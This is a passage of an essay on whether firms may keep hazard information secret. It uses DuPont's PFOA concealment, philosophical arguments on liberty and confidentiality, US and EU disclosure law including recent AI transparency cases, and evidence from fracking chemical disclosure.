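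By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 3M, which supplied the PFOA, told DuPont about a study in which exposed rat fetuses developed eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven workers who had been exposed while pregnant. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the babies had eye or nostril defects. Seven babies are too few to prove much, but DuPont took the results seriously enough to move women out of the PFOA unit. It did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

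In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public places around the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or continue without controls. They understood that the medical and legal departments favored stopping. The company continued without controls and more than doubled production.

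The executives may not have believed they were hurting anyone. A memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, though the memo left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to harm people, but they did find that the company chose not to investigate further. When water near the plant exceeded DuPont's own guideline of one part per billion, the company worked on revising the guideline.

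The public found out because of a farming family, the Tennants, whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained company documents and sent copies to the EPA in March 2001. Federal law required manufacturers to tell the agency immediately if they had information that reasonably supported the conclusion that a chemical posed a substantial risk. In a memorandum on the case, the EPA listed eight violations, seven of them failures to report such information. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on research and school safety projects.

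The maximum daily fines for withholding just the 1981 blood results for nearly twenty years would have totaled $183.8 million. The agency settled for far less, partly because a judge might have found the results less significant than the agency did, or ruled that some or all of the claim was too old.

The lawsuits cost DuPont much more. Under a class settlement approved in 2005, it paid for water treatment and a study of about 69,000 residents, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit recounted in *Travis Abbott v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (2022). In 2012 three independent scientists reported probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, and no probable link for about 50 others. In 2017 DuPont settled about 3,500 individual cases for $670.7 million. Travis Abbott, who had been exposed to the water since he was six and had lost both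 testicles to cancer, sued later that year. A jury awarded him $40 million, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

### A trade secret, or plain concealment?

DuPont does not seem to have relied on trade secrecy to justify its silence. In response to the EPA's charges, it argued that the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted, that too much time had passed, and that the agency had waived some violations during an earlier audit program. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently and admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

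DuPont did claim that the identities of other PFOA-related chemicals, the subject of three 1997 rat studies, were confidential business information. The EPA said the company should have reported the studies in 1997, but DuPont submitted them, with that claim, in 2004, more than seven years late. If it could report them in confidence then, the need to protect the chemicals' names is a poor excuse for not having done so earlier.

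DuPont also did not treat the information as a valuable asset. Firms usually record and guard valuable secrets, but according to Shapira and Zingales, one of DuPont's lawyers held workshops to teach employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA's effects. The blood tests and water samples would have been of little use to a competitor who wanted to make better Teflon. They were dangerous to DuPont because regulators, neighbors and juries might use them against the company, so the PFOA case is mainly one of concealment.

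### Turning the argument around

DuPont meets the conditions for unjust enrichment better than its neighbors do. It benefited by not paying for the incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars, after discounting future costs. This benefit came at the expense of the people who drank the water. Shapira and Zingales estimate the cost to their health at $369 million or more, counting only the six linked diseases among 70,000 people. DuPont had no just ground for leaving this cost to its neighbors, who did not know about it and so could not have agreed to bear it.

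A skeptic could say that this merely restates the wrong of imposing a risk, and it's true that enrichment is not an independent wrong here. If DuPont was entitled to release PFOA, it was entitled to the money it saved. If it wasn't, it wronged its neighbors by exposing them, and its profit adds nothing to their complaint. But enrichment isn't an independent wrong in the case of the thieving rival either, where the wrong is the bribe or the broken promise. So a firm that accepts the argument against its rivals can't reject it on this ground when its neighbors use it.

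Unlike a claim for damages, the argument can apply when nobody can prove a loss. In *Edwards v. Lee's Administrator* (1936), a Kentucky landowner ran tours through a cave whose only entrance was on his property, although part of it lay under his neighbor Lee's land. Lee had no way to reach the cave and lost nothing from the tours, but the court still awarded his side a share of the profits. A company that disposes of waste in its neighbors' groundwater similarly saves money by using something that belongs to other people, even if, as with the third chemical in Hansson's example, no patient can show what caused her cancer.

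But returning the gain would often be a poor remedy by itself. The $18.8 million that DuPont saved is only about a twentieth of the estimated harm. The gain could arguably include all its profits from using PFOA, about $1.1 billion, because informed neighbors could have refused to be exposed at any price, though DuPont could have built the incinerator and kept nearly all of that money. The principle that people should not profit from a wrong doesn't determine which figure to use, so the victims' losses are a better starting point.

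A company that had to return only its savings, and only if caught, would also gain on average by polluting. Even much larger sanctions may have been too small to deter DuPont. The payments Shapira and Zingales counted through 2017 came so late that, discounted to 1984, they were worth only about $100 million. At that price, polluting without an incinerator was profitable if the executives thought the chance of being caught was below 19 percent.

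The EPA also had to consider what DuPont had gained. Using its usual methods for reporting violations, it concluded that the economic benefit of not reporting was much less than the penalty. That estimate seems too low if not reporting also let DuPont avoid the cost of the incinerator, since $18.8 million in 1984 was worth more than the $10.25 million penalty in 2005. Nobody can be sure that an earlier report would have led regulators to demand an incinerator. But a penalty based on the cost of filing a report would leave out the main reason a company might not file one, which is to avoid the controls regulators could then require.

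The reversed argument about unjust enrichment applies only to a firm that creates a risk for other people and stays silent to avoid paying for it. The mining company that kept quiet about natural arsenic saved nothing at the villagers' expense, because it had not put the arsenic there.

### When a rival reads the warning

The original argument still has some force when a competitor uses a warning meant for neighbors. Suppose again that naming a solvent reveals a factory's method, and a rival copies that method. The rival has not bribed anyone or broken a promise, so it has done nothing wrong on the stricter view. On the majority's view in INS, it may still be unjustly profiting from the factory's work.

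The U.S. Supreme Court saw no clear unfairness in INS and AP using each other's stories as "tips," which they checked for themselves before selling the results, but it objected to INS taking AP's stories whole. A rival that learns the name of a solvent and then spends two years developing its own process has used a tip, while one that submits the factory's safety studies to a regulator as if it had done the tests itself is much more like INS.

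Even in the second case, the factory has a complaint against the rival, not against the people who needed the warning. Payment rules like those in the pesticide law would answer that complaint. If the only useful warning reveals something about the method, the neighbors should still get it, even though a competitor might read it too.

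## Does freedom of enterprise include a freedom to stay silent about risk?

The incentive, property and unjust enrichment arguments all depend on a firm's investment in its information, but an appeal to freedom of enterprise does not. People ordinarily don't have to give a reason for keeping their plans to themselves, choosing whom to trust or working without rivals watching them. If the people who run a chemical plant have the same freedom, the plant's neighbors must explain why the company should tell them anything.

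### Ideas and the people who have them

In her 1991 reply to Hettinger, the business ethicist Lynn Paine defended trade secrets on the ground that ideas come from people, who decide whether to share them. She thought Hettinger was treating ideas like land, as a common stock to be divided up. A woman who writes a restaurant plan in her diary has not offered it to the public. A law that made her publish it would invade her privacy and probably change how she thought.

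Paine extended this right to ideas that people share in confidence. If telling one person meant losing control over who else found out, people would tell each other less, and friends and business partners would find it harder to cooperate. So someone who accepts a confidence should keep it, and someone who gets an idea through theft or lies overrides another person's decision about whom to tell. This view explains some features of trade secret law better than the incentive argument does. The law protects customer lists, which firms would keep anyway, and it lets competitors take products apart, which is odd if its purpose is to protect inventors from imitators.

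The philosopher Sissela Bok had given a related account in *Secrets* (1982). In a passage that Lee reproduces for students in *Bok*, she says that control over secrecy protects what we are, intend, do and own. Without any such control, she thought, people "could not remain either sane or free."

Paine thought the right to silence had limits. She accepted that sellers must tell buyers about hidden defects and about the health and safety risks of using the goods, and that a person's relationships, undertakings and even the acquisition of particular information can create a duty to disclose. She did not discuss people who live near a factory, but a company that learns its containment wall is failing has acquired the kind of information that might create such a duty. Paine expected her disagreement with Hettinger to matter most where neither secrecy nor openness is critical to immediate human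 needs, and safe drinking water is among the most immediate of those needs. Her argument therefore puts the burden of proof on the neighbors, but they can often meet it.

### Whose freedom is it?

Paine's deepest reason for protecting secrets is that forced disclosure would distort a person's thoughts. That reason does not apply to a corporation's tank inspection report, because a corporation has no inner life. Paine saw that corporations were a difficult case, and asked whether it mattered if a company had two members or 100,000.

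She defended corporate secrets by describing how people would suffer without them. She imagined three entrepreneurs who show a cookie recipe to a possible investor. He sells it to a multinational, which bakes the same cookies more cheaply and puts them out of business. She also expected that employers who could not rely on the law would hire relatives and friends, leaving fewer openings for people without connections. These are good reasons to protect a company's secrets from people who would betray them. But because these reasons all concern human interests, they have to be weighed against the interests of other people, including those who live downstream.

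Some privacy interests inside a company are as strong as any individual's. When DuPont monitored seven babies whose mothers had worked with PFOA, the mothers had a strong claim to keep their medical records private. But that claim belonged to the mothers, and DuPont could have reported two birth defects among the seven babies without naming anyone.

American courts have been skeptical about corporate privacy. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers objected to an order to report how they were complying with an earlier ruling against them. The Supreme Court replied that corporations "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy." In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Court held that the exemption for "personal privacy" in the federal freedom of information law does not cover companies. A separate exemption in the same law protects trade secrets.

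A corporation also differs from a person in that it can keep a secret only by restricting other people's freedom, since everyone who knows the secret has to stay silent. Paine conceded that employers often restrict former employees more than they need to, partly because it is hard to separate an employer's secrets from the general skills a worker has learned on the job. The inventors whom Contigiani and colleagues studied could lose a new job because of what they knew. A competitor that buys a formula in good faith may have to stop using it after learning that it was stolen. These restrictions may be worthwhile, but anyone who defends trade secrecy in the name of liberty has to take them into account.

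A company's claim to silence is weaker when it has power over other people's safety, whether it is large or small. Size still matters somewhat, since a secret shared by 10,000 employees is hardly intimate, and a large company usually has more influence over the officials who are supposed to watch it. But a large greeting card company may endanger nobody, while Freedom Industries, which was tiny compared with DuPont, cut off the tap water of 300,000 people.

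### What a promise can give away

A firm may say that it is willing to speak but has promised a supplier not to. Lee's *Four Arguments for Confidentiality* summarizes Bok's explanation that such promises bind because whoever makes one gives up part of her own freedom of action. An engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement, for example, gives up her freedom to describe her employer's process to a competitor, and she wrongs her employer if she does it anyway.

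The same explanation shows why there is a limit to what the engineer can promise. People can give away only what is theirs, and a neighbor's claim to a warning does not belong to her, her employer or the supplier. A tenant who promises all her savings to her brother still owes her landlord the rent. In Hohfeld's terms, two parties who create duties to each other by agreement have no power to cancel a duty that one of them owes to someone else.

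The supplier may still have a fair complaint if its customer reveals the recipe. The customer made a promise it could not keep without wronging its neighbors, and it should have foreseen this. Before signing, it could have insisted on an exception for hazards or bought a different ingredient. If it did neither, it may owe the supplier compensation, but its mistake doesn't justify leaving the neighbors in danger.

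Lee's *Bok on Confidentiality* quotes Bok's definition, which requires people to protect confidences only "under certain circumstances." Bok's article *The Limits of Confidentiality* (Bok, 1983) begins with doctors, lawyers and priests, and observes that accountants, bankers and others increasingly claim a similar duty of secrecy, partly to support their claim to professional status. A supply contract resembles a priest's duty of secrecy even less, and even the therapists in *Tarasoff* could not rely on confidentiality.

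### Mill and the label on the bottle

*On Liberty* (Mill, 1859), a famous defense of individual liberty, gives little support to a firm that hides a danger. Mill held that people need not answer to society for conduct that concerns only their own interests, but trade is never such conduct, because selling to the public affects other people. He supported free trade because he thought it produced cheap, good products, an argument he kept separate from the one for individual liberty. He accepted that the state may in principle make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. He thought every restraint was an evil in itself, so he would have opposed a useless disclosure law, but mainly because it was useless.

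This may underrate what a business can mean to its owner. Someone who has spent thirty years building up a bakery may care about running it her own way as much as a poet cares about poems. But even if she had all the liberty Mill gave to individuals, she would not be entitled to endanger her neighbors, since individuals aren't entitled to do that either.

Mill comes closest to the question of warnings when he discusses poisons. He opposed banning their sale, because they have legitimate uses, and he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain. But he thought the state could require a label warning of the danger, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" about it. He also thought it could make sellers record who bought the poison, how much and for what purpose, which would deter murderers without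 much troubling anyone else.

He compared the buyer to a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the man, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the bridge might hold, the bystander should tell him about the danger and let him choose.

In these examples a warning is enough because the person who gets it decides whether to take the risk. A woman who lives below a tank farm has made no such decision. She has no more reason than the buyer to want to be ignorant, so Mill's argument for the label applies to her too. But she may be entitled to more than a label, because the danger comes from someone else's conduct, which society may regulate or stop. Requiring a warning is among the mildest measures Mill's principles would allow.

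His principles are much more favorable to secrets that hurt only competitors. He thought that someone who wins a contest may disappoint the losers without wronging them, unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery. So a company that outsells its rivals with a better recipe does not wrong them by keeping it secret.

### Freedom to conduct a business in Europe

Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly recognizes the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices." Under Article 52, a law may limit this freedom if it respects the essence of the freedom and is necessary and proportionate to serving the general interest or protecting other people's rights. A law requiring a warning must pass that test, which should not be difficult if the danger is real and the warning reveals no more than people need.

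The European Court of Justice applied the same idea of proportionality to animal feed recipes in *ABNA* (2005), before the Charter became binding. After a series of food scares, the EU had required feed makers to list the percentage of each ingredient on the label, to within 15 percent either way, and to give the exact percentages to any customer who asked. The court upheld the labeling rule as a measure to protect public health, but struck down the duty to give exact percentages, which would have exposed the makers' formulas and went further than public health required.

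The same reasoning would let a state require a factory to tell its neighbors that it stores between 50 and 100 tons of chlorine. The state would need a better reason to make the factory publish a figure that a competitor could use to calculate the factory's output.

### Compelled speech in the United States

American companies usually object to disclosure laws on free speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and courts apply it to companies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court may use, and the outcome often depends on which one the court chooses.

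The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court called his interest in leaving out such facts "minimal." Under this test, a state may require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. The intermediate test for commercial speech requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Few laws pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

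In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because it considered abortion a controversial topic. The majority added that it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible."

That should protect most warnings about chemicals, but lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a warning controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule requiring shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Courts later blocked cancer warnings for acrylamide, which forms when some foods are fried or baked, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

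Taken too far, this reasoning would reward secrecy. Evidence about a new hazard is usually disputed at first, and a firm that hides its own studies helps keep it disputed. A state can often avoid this problem by requiring firms to disclose evidence rather than endorse a conclusion. For example, it could require the manufacturer of glyphosate to publish its tumor studies without requiring it to say that glyphosate causes cancer.

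The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction on November 9, 2026, in a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and from 2027 would have added emissions from their suppliers and customers. The other requires companies to publish the financial risks that climate change poses to them. The court let the state collect the figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy, reasoning that these were facts about a company's own operations that investors could use. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared these disclosures to product warnings and noted that companies did not have to accept blame or endorse California's policies. The court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting of this kind reduced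 emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

The court held that the other two requirements probably fail strict scrutiny. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that they would have required companies to collect or estimate data on suppliers they did not control, and to predict future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage. The ruling is preliminary, and one of the three judges dissented in part.

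Most information about a hidden hazard is on the safer side of this line, because the contents of a tank, the thickness of its wall and the result of a toxicity test are facts about a firm's own operations or products. The court's reasoning about who receives the information is less reassuring. It treated emissions figures as commercial speech because investors could use them, and Judge Bernal treated California's training data law similarly because it helps people choose between AI models. In the extracts printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he sees nothing political about a customer wanting to know whether a model was trained on particular medical data. But Charleston's residents were neither investors in Freedom Industries nor its customers. A court that applied the commercial test literally could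 give a warning to third parties less protection than a warning to customers, although third parties have the stronger moral claim.

California could reply that investors also want to know about a broken wall. A state could also have firms report to an agency, which would then issue the warning itself. In *NIFLA* the Supreme Court similarly suggested that California could advertise its own services instead of making the clinics do it. However, California already knew what services it offered. It could not announce a chemical leak that a company had not reported, so companies would still need some duty to tell the state.

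xAI's appeal may clarify how much room states have. The company, now called SpaceXAI, wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny to the training data law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling in its favor could also threaten laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose safety information, though opponents of the suit think this unlikely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. This fits one of the Supreme Court's own reasons for protecting commercial speech, which is that customers benefit from the information. It would be strange to use that protection mainly to keep information from people.

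### Small firms and political pressure

A firm may have good reason to fear a broad duty to disclose even if it has no right to hide a danger. Stempel (2026) reported in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that opponents said the laws would impose massive costs. Such costs fall hardest on small firms. If a report costs $100,000, a company with $1 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of its revenue on it, while one with $2 million spends 5 percent. The small firm may close or sell itself to a large competitor that already employs people to do this paperwork.

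California dealt with this by exempting smaller companies. The emissions law applies to companies with annual revenue above $1 billion (about 1,971 companies) and the risk law to those above $500 million (about 2,675), according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Revenue is a poor threshold for local hazards, though, because it would have exempted Freedom Industries. A better rule would depend on how much of a dangerous substance a firm keeps and how many people it could hurt. A bakery with a few bottles of bleach would have nothing to report. A small tank farm would fill in a short form using its suppliers' data sheets, and a firm that couldn't afford to do this probably couldn't afford to inspect its tanks either.

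Political pressure is a more serious worry. An official who may demand any document that bears on "risk" can use that power against a company whose owner supports the other party. Campaigners could use the reports to harass a lawful but unpopular business, such as an abortion clinic or a laboratory that experiments on animals. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented the challengers to the climate laws, said the laws conscripted businesses into "state-sponsored climate advocacy." Mill thought governments were more likely to abuse their power to prevent harm than their power to punish it, because almost any freedom can be said to make some crime easier.

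These dangers justify limits on what officials may ask for. The law should list the required facts in advance and apply to every firm that poses the same danger. Firms should be able to challenge excessive demands in court. An animal laboratory might have to tell its neighbors which infectious agents it keeps, but not the names of its staff. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

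That advice needs one qualification, because people sometimes most need a judgment about danger. An engineer's prediction that a tank has a 10 percent chance of failing this year is more useful to the neighbors than the tank's dimensions. The Ninth Circuit suggested a partial answer in 2024, when it blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It indicated that the state could make companies disclose their existing policies, rather than make them address politically charged categories chosen by the state. By the same reasoning, a state might require a firm to hand over an estimate its engineers have already made. Since a firm could respond by making no estimates, the state should also require specific tests, such as measuring the thickness of the tank's wall every two years, and publish the results without requiring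 the firm to comment on them.

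## How has the law separated hazards from secrets, and what happened?

A law that makes firms reveal dangers but lets them keep their methods secret works only if somebody can tell the two apart. Legislators have tried to separate them in chemical and environmental law since the 1970s, drawing the line in different places. Fracking is the best test of the results, because American states began requiring drillers to publish their chemicals at different times, and nearly all of them let drillers keep some ingredients secret.

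### A secret name and a public danger

In December 1984 a toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people nearby. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act requires companies to tell state and local officials which hazardous chemicals they store and how much. Many factories must also report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year.

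A company may withhold only a chemical's specific identity from these reports as a trade secret. It must give the chemical's general class instead, and send the name to the EPA with its reasons. The U.S. Code requires the company to show four things: that it has kept the name confidential, that no other law makes the name public, that disclosure would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position, and that nobody could readily discover the name by reverse engineering. EPA's *Instructions for Completing the EPCRA Trade Secret Substantiation Form* (2024) turn this test into six questions. Anyone may petition the EPA to review a claim, but the agency doesn't have to review claims that nobody challenges.

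Even if a company succeeds in claiming a chemical's name as a trade secret, officials must identify the chemical's harmful effects and describe them to anyone who asks. A doctor or nurse treating an exposed patient in an emergency can get the name immediately and sign a confidentiality agreement later. In less urgent cases, the doctor must sign first and explain in writing why the name would help. Companies can't claim secrecy in the notices they must send after an accidental release, according to EPA (2022).

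These rules give each person roughly what she needs. A resident learns that the plant stores 20 tons of a chemical that damages the lungs, and her doctor can learn which one. The main weakness is that an independent toxicologist who knows only the chemical's general class has to trust the official summary of its effects. The law also can't make officials use the information they receive, as the Elk River spill showed.

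### Publishing the studies

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 protects confidential business information, but not evidence of harm. If the EPA holds a health and safety study of a chemical on the market, the agency can't refuse a request for the study on the grounds of commercial confidentiality. It must still remove anything that would reveal how a company makes the chemical, or the proportions of a mixture.

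This leaves open whether the chemical's name is part of the study. Around 2010 the EPA adopted a policy that it usually was. Lawyers writing in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2012) urged the agency to reconsider because companies regarded some names as trade secrets. A name can help a competitor, but a study showing that "substance X" deforms rat fetuses is of little use to a family that wants to know whether the chemical is in its well.

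Congress rewrote the secrecy rules in 2016 but did not fully settle this. A company that keeps a chemical's name secret must now supply a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as possible without revealing the secret. The EPA must also assign each such chemical a code and use it consistently, so that readers can at least find all the public information about that chemical.

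The 2016 changes had more effect on who checks secrecy claims. The U.S. Code now requires the EPA to review nearly every claim that hides the name of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of most other claims, generally within 90 days. Approved claims last ten years, after which the company must justify them again, so the first ones came up for renewal in 2026. However, a claim stands if the agency misses its deadline, and companies don't have to justify keeping some information secret, such as manufacturing processes, customers' names and the full recipe of a mixture.

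The EPA must still release secrets after the 2016 changes when people face an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider the cost to the company when it decides. Doctors and emergency workers have access similar to that under the 1986 act. Firms have some protection against leaks, because an official who willfully discloses a protected secret can go to prison for up to a year.

None of this helps with a study that the agency never receives, such as the blood results on PFOA that DuPont kept to itself.

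### What counts as an emission?

European law limits trade secrecy for information about emissions into the environment. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public access to environmental information, authorities may withhold information to protect commercial secrets, but they must release information about emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. EU law goes further and treats the public interest in disclosing information about emissions as overriding, so authorities can't weigh it against a company's losses. The reach of these rules therefore depends on what "emissions" means. A definition limited to chimney smoke would make them nearly useless for pesticides, while one that included anything connected with a substance that ends up outdoors would leave hardly any chemical company with a secret.

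The European Court of Justice rejected both readings in *Bayer CropScience* on November 23, 2016. A Dutch foundation that protects bees wanted documents about pesticides, including the insecticide imidacloprid. The court held that spraying a pesticide is an emission, and that the rule also covers future releases foreseeable under normal or realistic conditions of use. People are entitled to know what is released, how much, when and where, and to see studies of how the substance drifts, what residue it leaves and what it does to the environment.

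In the other case, Greenpeace Nederland and Pesticide Action Network Europe had asked the European Commission for documents from the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. A lower court ordered the Commission to release them because they had a sufficiently direct link to emissions. The Court of Justice found this test too broad, since almost everything about a product has some link to its release, and sent the case back. In 2018 the lower court ruled against Greenpeace. It held that the details at issue, such as the impurities in glyphosate as it leaves the factory, were not information about emissions, because farmers spray finished products that contain glyphosate and other ingredients.

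The Court of Justice had also said, though, that the public must be able to check whether an official assessment of emissions is correct. This mattered in March 2019, when the lower court decided two cases against the European Food Safety Authority, which had refused to release unpublished glyphosate studies. Anthony Tweedale, a campaigner, had asked for toxicity studies, and four members of the European Parliament had asked for cancer studies. The authority argued that the studies were not about emissions because laboratory animals had received doses unlike any that people would encounter. The court replied that a study's purpose matters more than the conditions of the experiment. These studies had helped the authority decide how much glyphosate people could safely consume, so the public could see them.

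The results match the moral distinction between hazard information and know-how fairly well. Information about a substance's effects on people after it leaves the factory is public, while the company's method of making it is usually protected. Since 2021 the authority has also had to publish most company-submitted studies without waiting for a request, and companies may ask it to withhold only certain details, such as the manufacturing process.

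The test is less useful for accidents, because the Court of Justice excluded purely hypothetical emissions and a tank that may burst hasn't yet emitted anything. People who live near such a tank have to rely on the EU's separate rules for sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances, or on ordinary requests for information, where a company's interest in secrecy can still weigh against disclosure.

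| Law | What a firm may keep secret | Who checks | What remains public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-Know Act (US) | A chemical's name | The EPA, after a petition or on its own initiative | The chemical's general class and harmful effects |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (US) | Processes, recipes and some names | The EPA, for nearly all names on the market and at least a quarter of most other claims | Health and safety studies |
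| Emissions rule (EU) | Manufacturing methods and other commercial details | The authority that holds the information, and then the courts | What enters the environment and what it does there |

### When reported reductions may not be real

The 1986 act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic releases that factories report. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half, though several things could make the figures fall without making the air cleaner. Supporters of disclosure often cite the decline as proof that publicity makes companies cut pollution, and Kraft (2014) drew on the inventory to consider what disclosure could achieve for fracking.

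Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower reported releases even when actual releases haven't fallen. Reporting thresholds can also exaggerate a decline. Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent, just above a 10,000-pound threshold, and releases 9,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 8,900. Its actual releases have fallen by 100 pounds, but its reported releases have fallen by 9,000, because it no longer has to report. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that thresholds could explain up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts.

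Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not confirm some of the large reductions companies had reported. They also checked the first digits of the figures, because in many sets of real measurements about 30 percent of the numbers begin with a 1. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some companies weren't reporting accurately.

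Even real reductions may have had other causes, such as tighter pollution laws. Nobody collected comparable figures before the inventory began, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. The inventory gave the public new information, but it is poor evidence of how much disclosure reduces pollution.

### How often did drillers claim secrecy?

Fracking forces water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure, which cracks the rock and releases oil or gas. In 2005 Congress exempted most fracking from the federal rules that protect drinking water from underground injection. But in 2010 Wyoming began requiring drillers to report each well's location, operator and chemicals, and other states followed. Most of these reports go to FracFocus, an online public registry. If a driller claims that an ingredient is a trade secret, the report gives its amount but not its name.

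Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020) examined 108,137 of these forms in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*. Drillers withheld 18 percent of the ingredients listed, or about 6 of the 35 entries on an average form. But about 87 percent of forms in 2018 had at least one secret entry. The share of ingredients is probably the fairer measure of how much drillers hid, although a single secret entry can stand for several chemicals. Even one secret entry may make a form useless to someone who wants to know whether a particular poison is in the ground.

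Secrecy has become more common. *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024) found at least one secret ingredient in 79.3 percent of disclosures for 2014 and 87.5 percent for 2022. The secret ingredients used over the nine years together weighed 10.4 billion pounds. This total is less alarming than it sounds because much of the increase came from larger wells and from the grains that hold the cracks open, which used to be mostly plain sand and now often have patented or secret coatings.

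The registry's designers had tried to make secrecy unnecessary. On the original form, drillers listed the ingredients of each product separately, so a rival could learn the recipe for, say, a corrosion inhibitor. A newer form puts the ingredients of all the products in one list, without showing which product each ingredient belongs to.

In the summer of 2016, just after the new form became the default, drillers withheld something on 76 percent of the new forms and 93 percent of the old ones. By the end of 2018, the figures were 88 percent for the new forms and 85 percent for the old ones. The new form may have looked better at first because the companies that tried it early were more willing to disclose.

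California uses the same kind of list but doesn't let drillers withhold names from it, and Trickey and colleagues found no secret ingredients on any of 370 forms there. Virginia's drillers also used the new form every time, but they could still claim secrecy and did so on 49 percent of their forms. Underhill and colleagues covered a longer period and found secrets in only 8 of California's 2,253 disclosures, all from offshore wells or jobs that began before the ban. The combined list therefore lets companies name every ingredient without publishing each product's recipe, but most won't do so unless they have to. Neither study examined whether suppliers kept their best products out of California, which would be a drawback of its rule.

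### Did the water get cleaner?

Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, measured pollution independently of what companies reported, which avoided the main problem with the Toxics Release Inventory. They combined records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states with 325,351 measurements of rivers, lakes and streams from 2006 to 2019. They looked for bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which are present at high concentrations in the wastewater from fracked wells.

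Because the states' disclosure rules took effect at different times, the researchers could compare areas with fracking to nearby areas without it, before and after each rule. If salt levels fell in both, the cause was probably something else, such as heavy rain, but a larger fall in the fracking areas would make disclosure a plausible cause. After the rules took effect, salt concentrations in the fracking areas fell by 9 to 14 percent relative to the others, although the result for bromide alone was generally not statistically significant.

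Several checks support this explanation. Salt levels did not fall significantly in places that had only conventional drilling, which the rules didn't cover. Controlling for other new regulations did not change the result. Before disclosure, salt levels near new wells usually rose three to six months after drilling began, when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. After disclosure, this rise was 22 percent smaller. Spills and similar incidents also became about 5 to 6 percent less frequent, though the incident data came from only four states and ended in 2015.

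The companies mostly kept drilling but handled their wastewater more carefully. More than 90 percent of the improvement came from cleaner wells rather than fewer wells. The researchers attribute this to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers ran more stories about fracking and the environment, campaign groups had more volunteers, and protests became more common. The water improved most in places that already had a local newspaper or an environmental group.

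The improvement was small in absolute terms. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Impact of Unconventional Oil and Gas Development*, had earlier found that new wells raised the concentrations of these salts only very slightly, to levels well below toxic limits. So the results are good evidence that disclosure changed how companies behaved, but they don't prove that it made anyone healthier.

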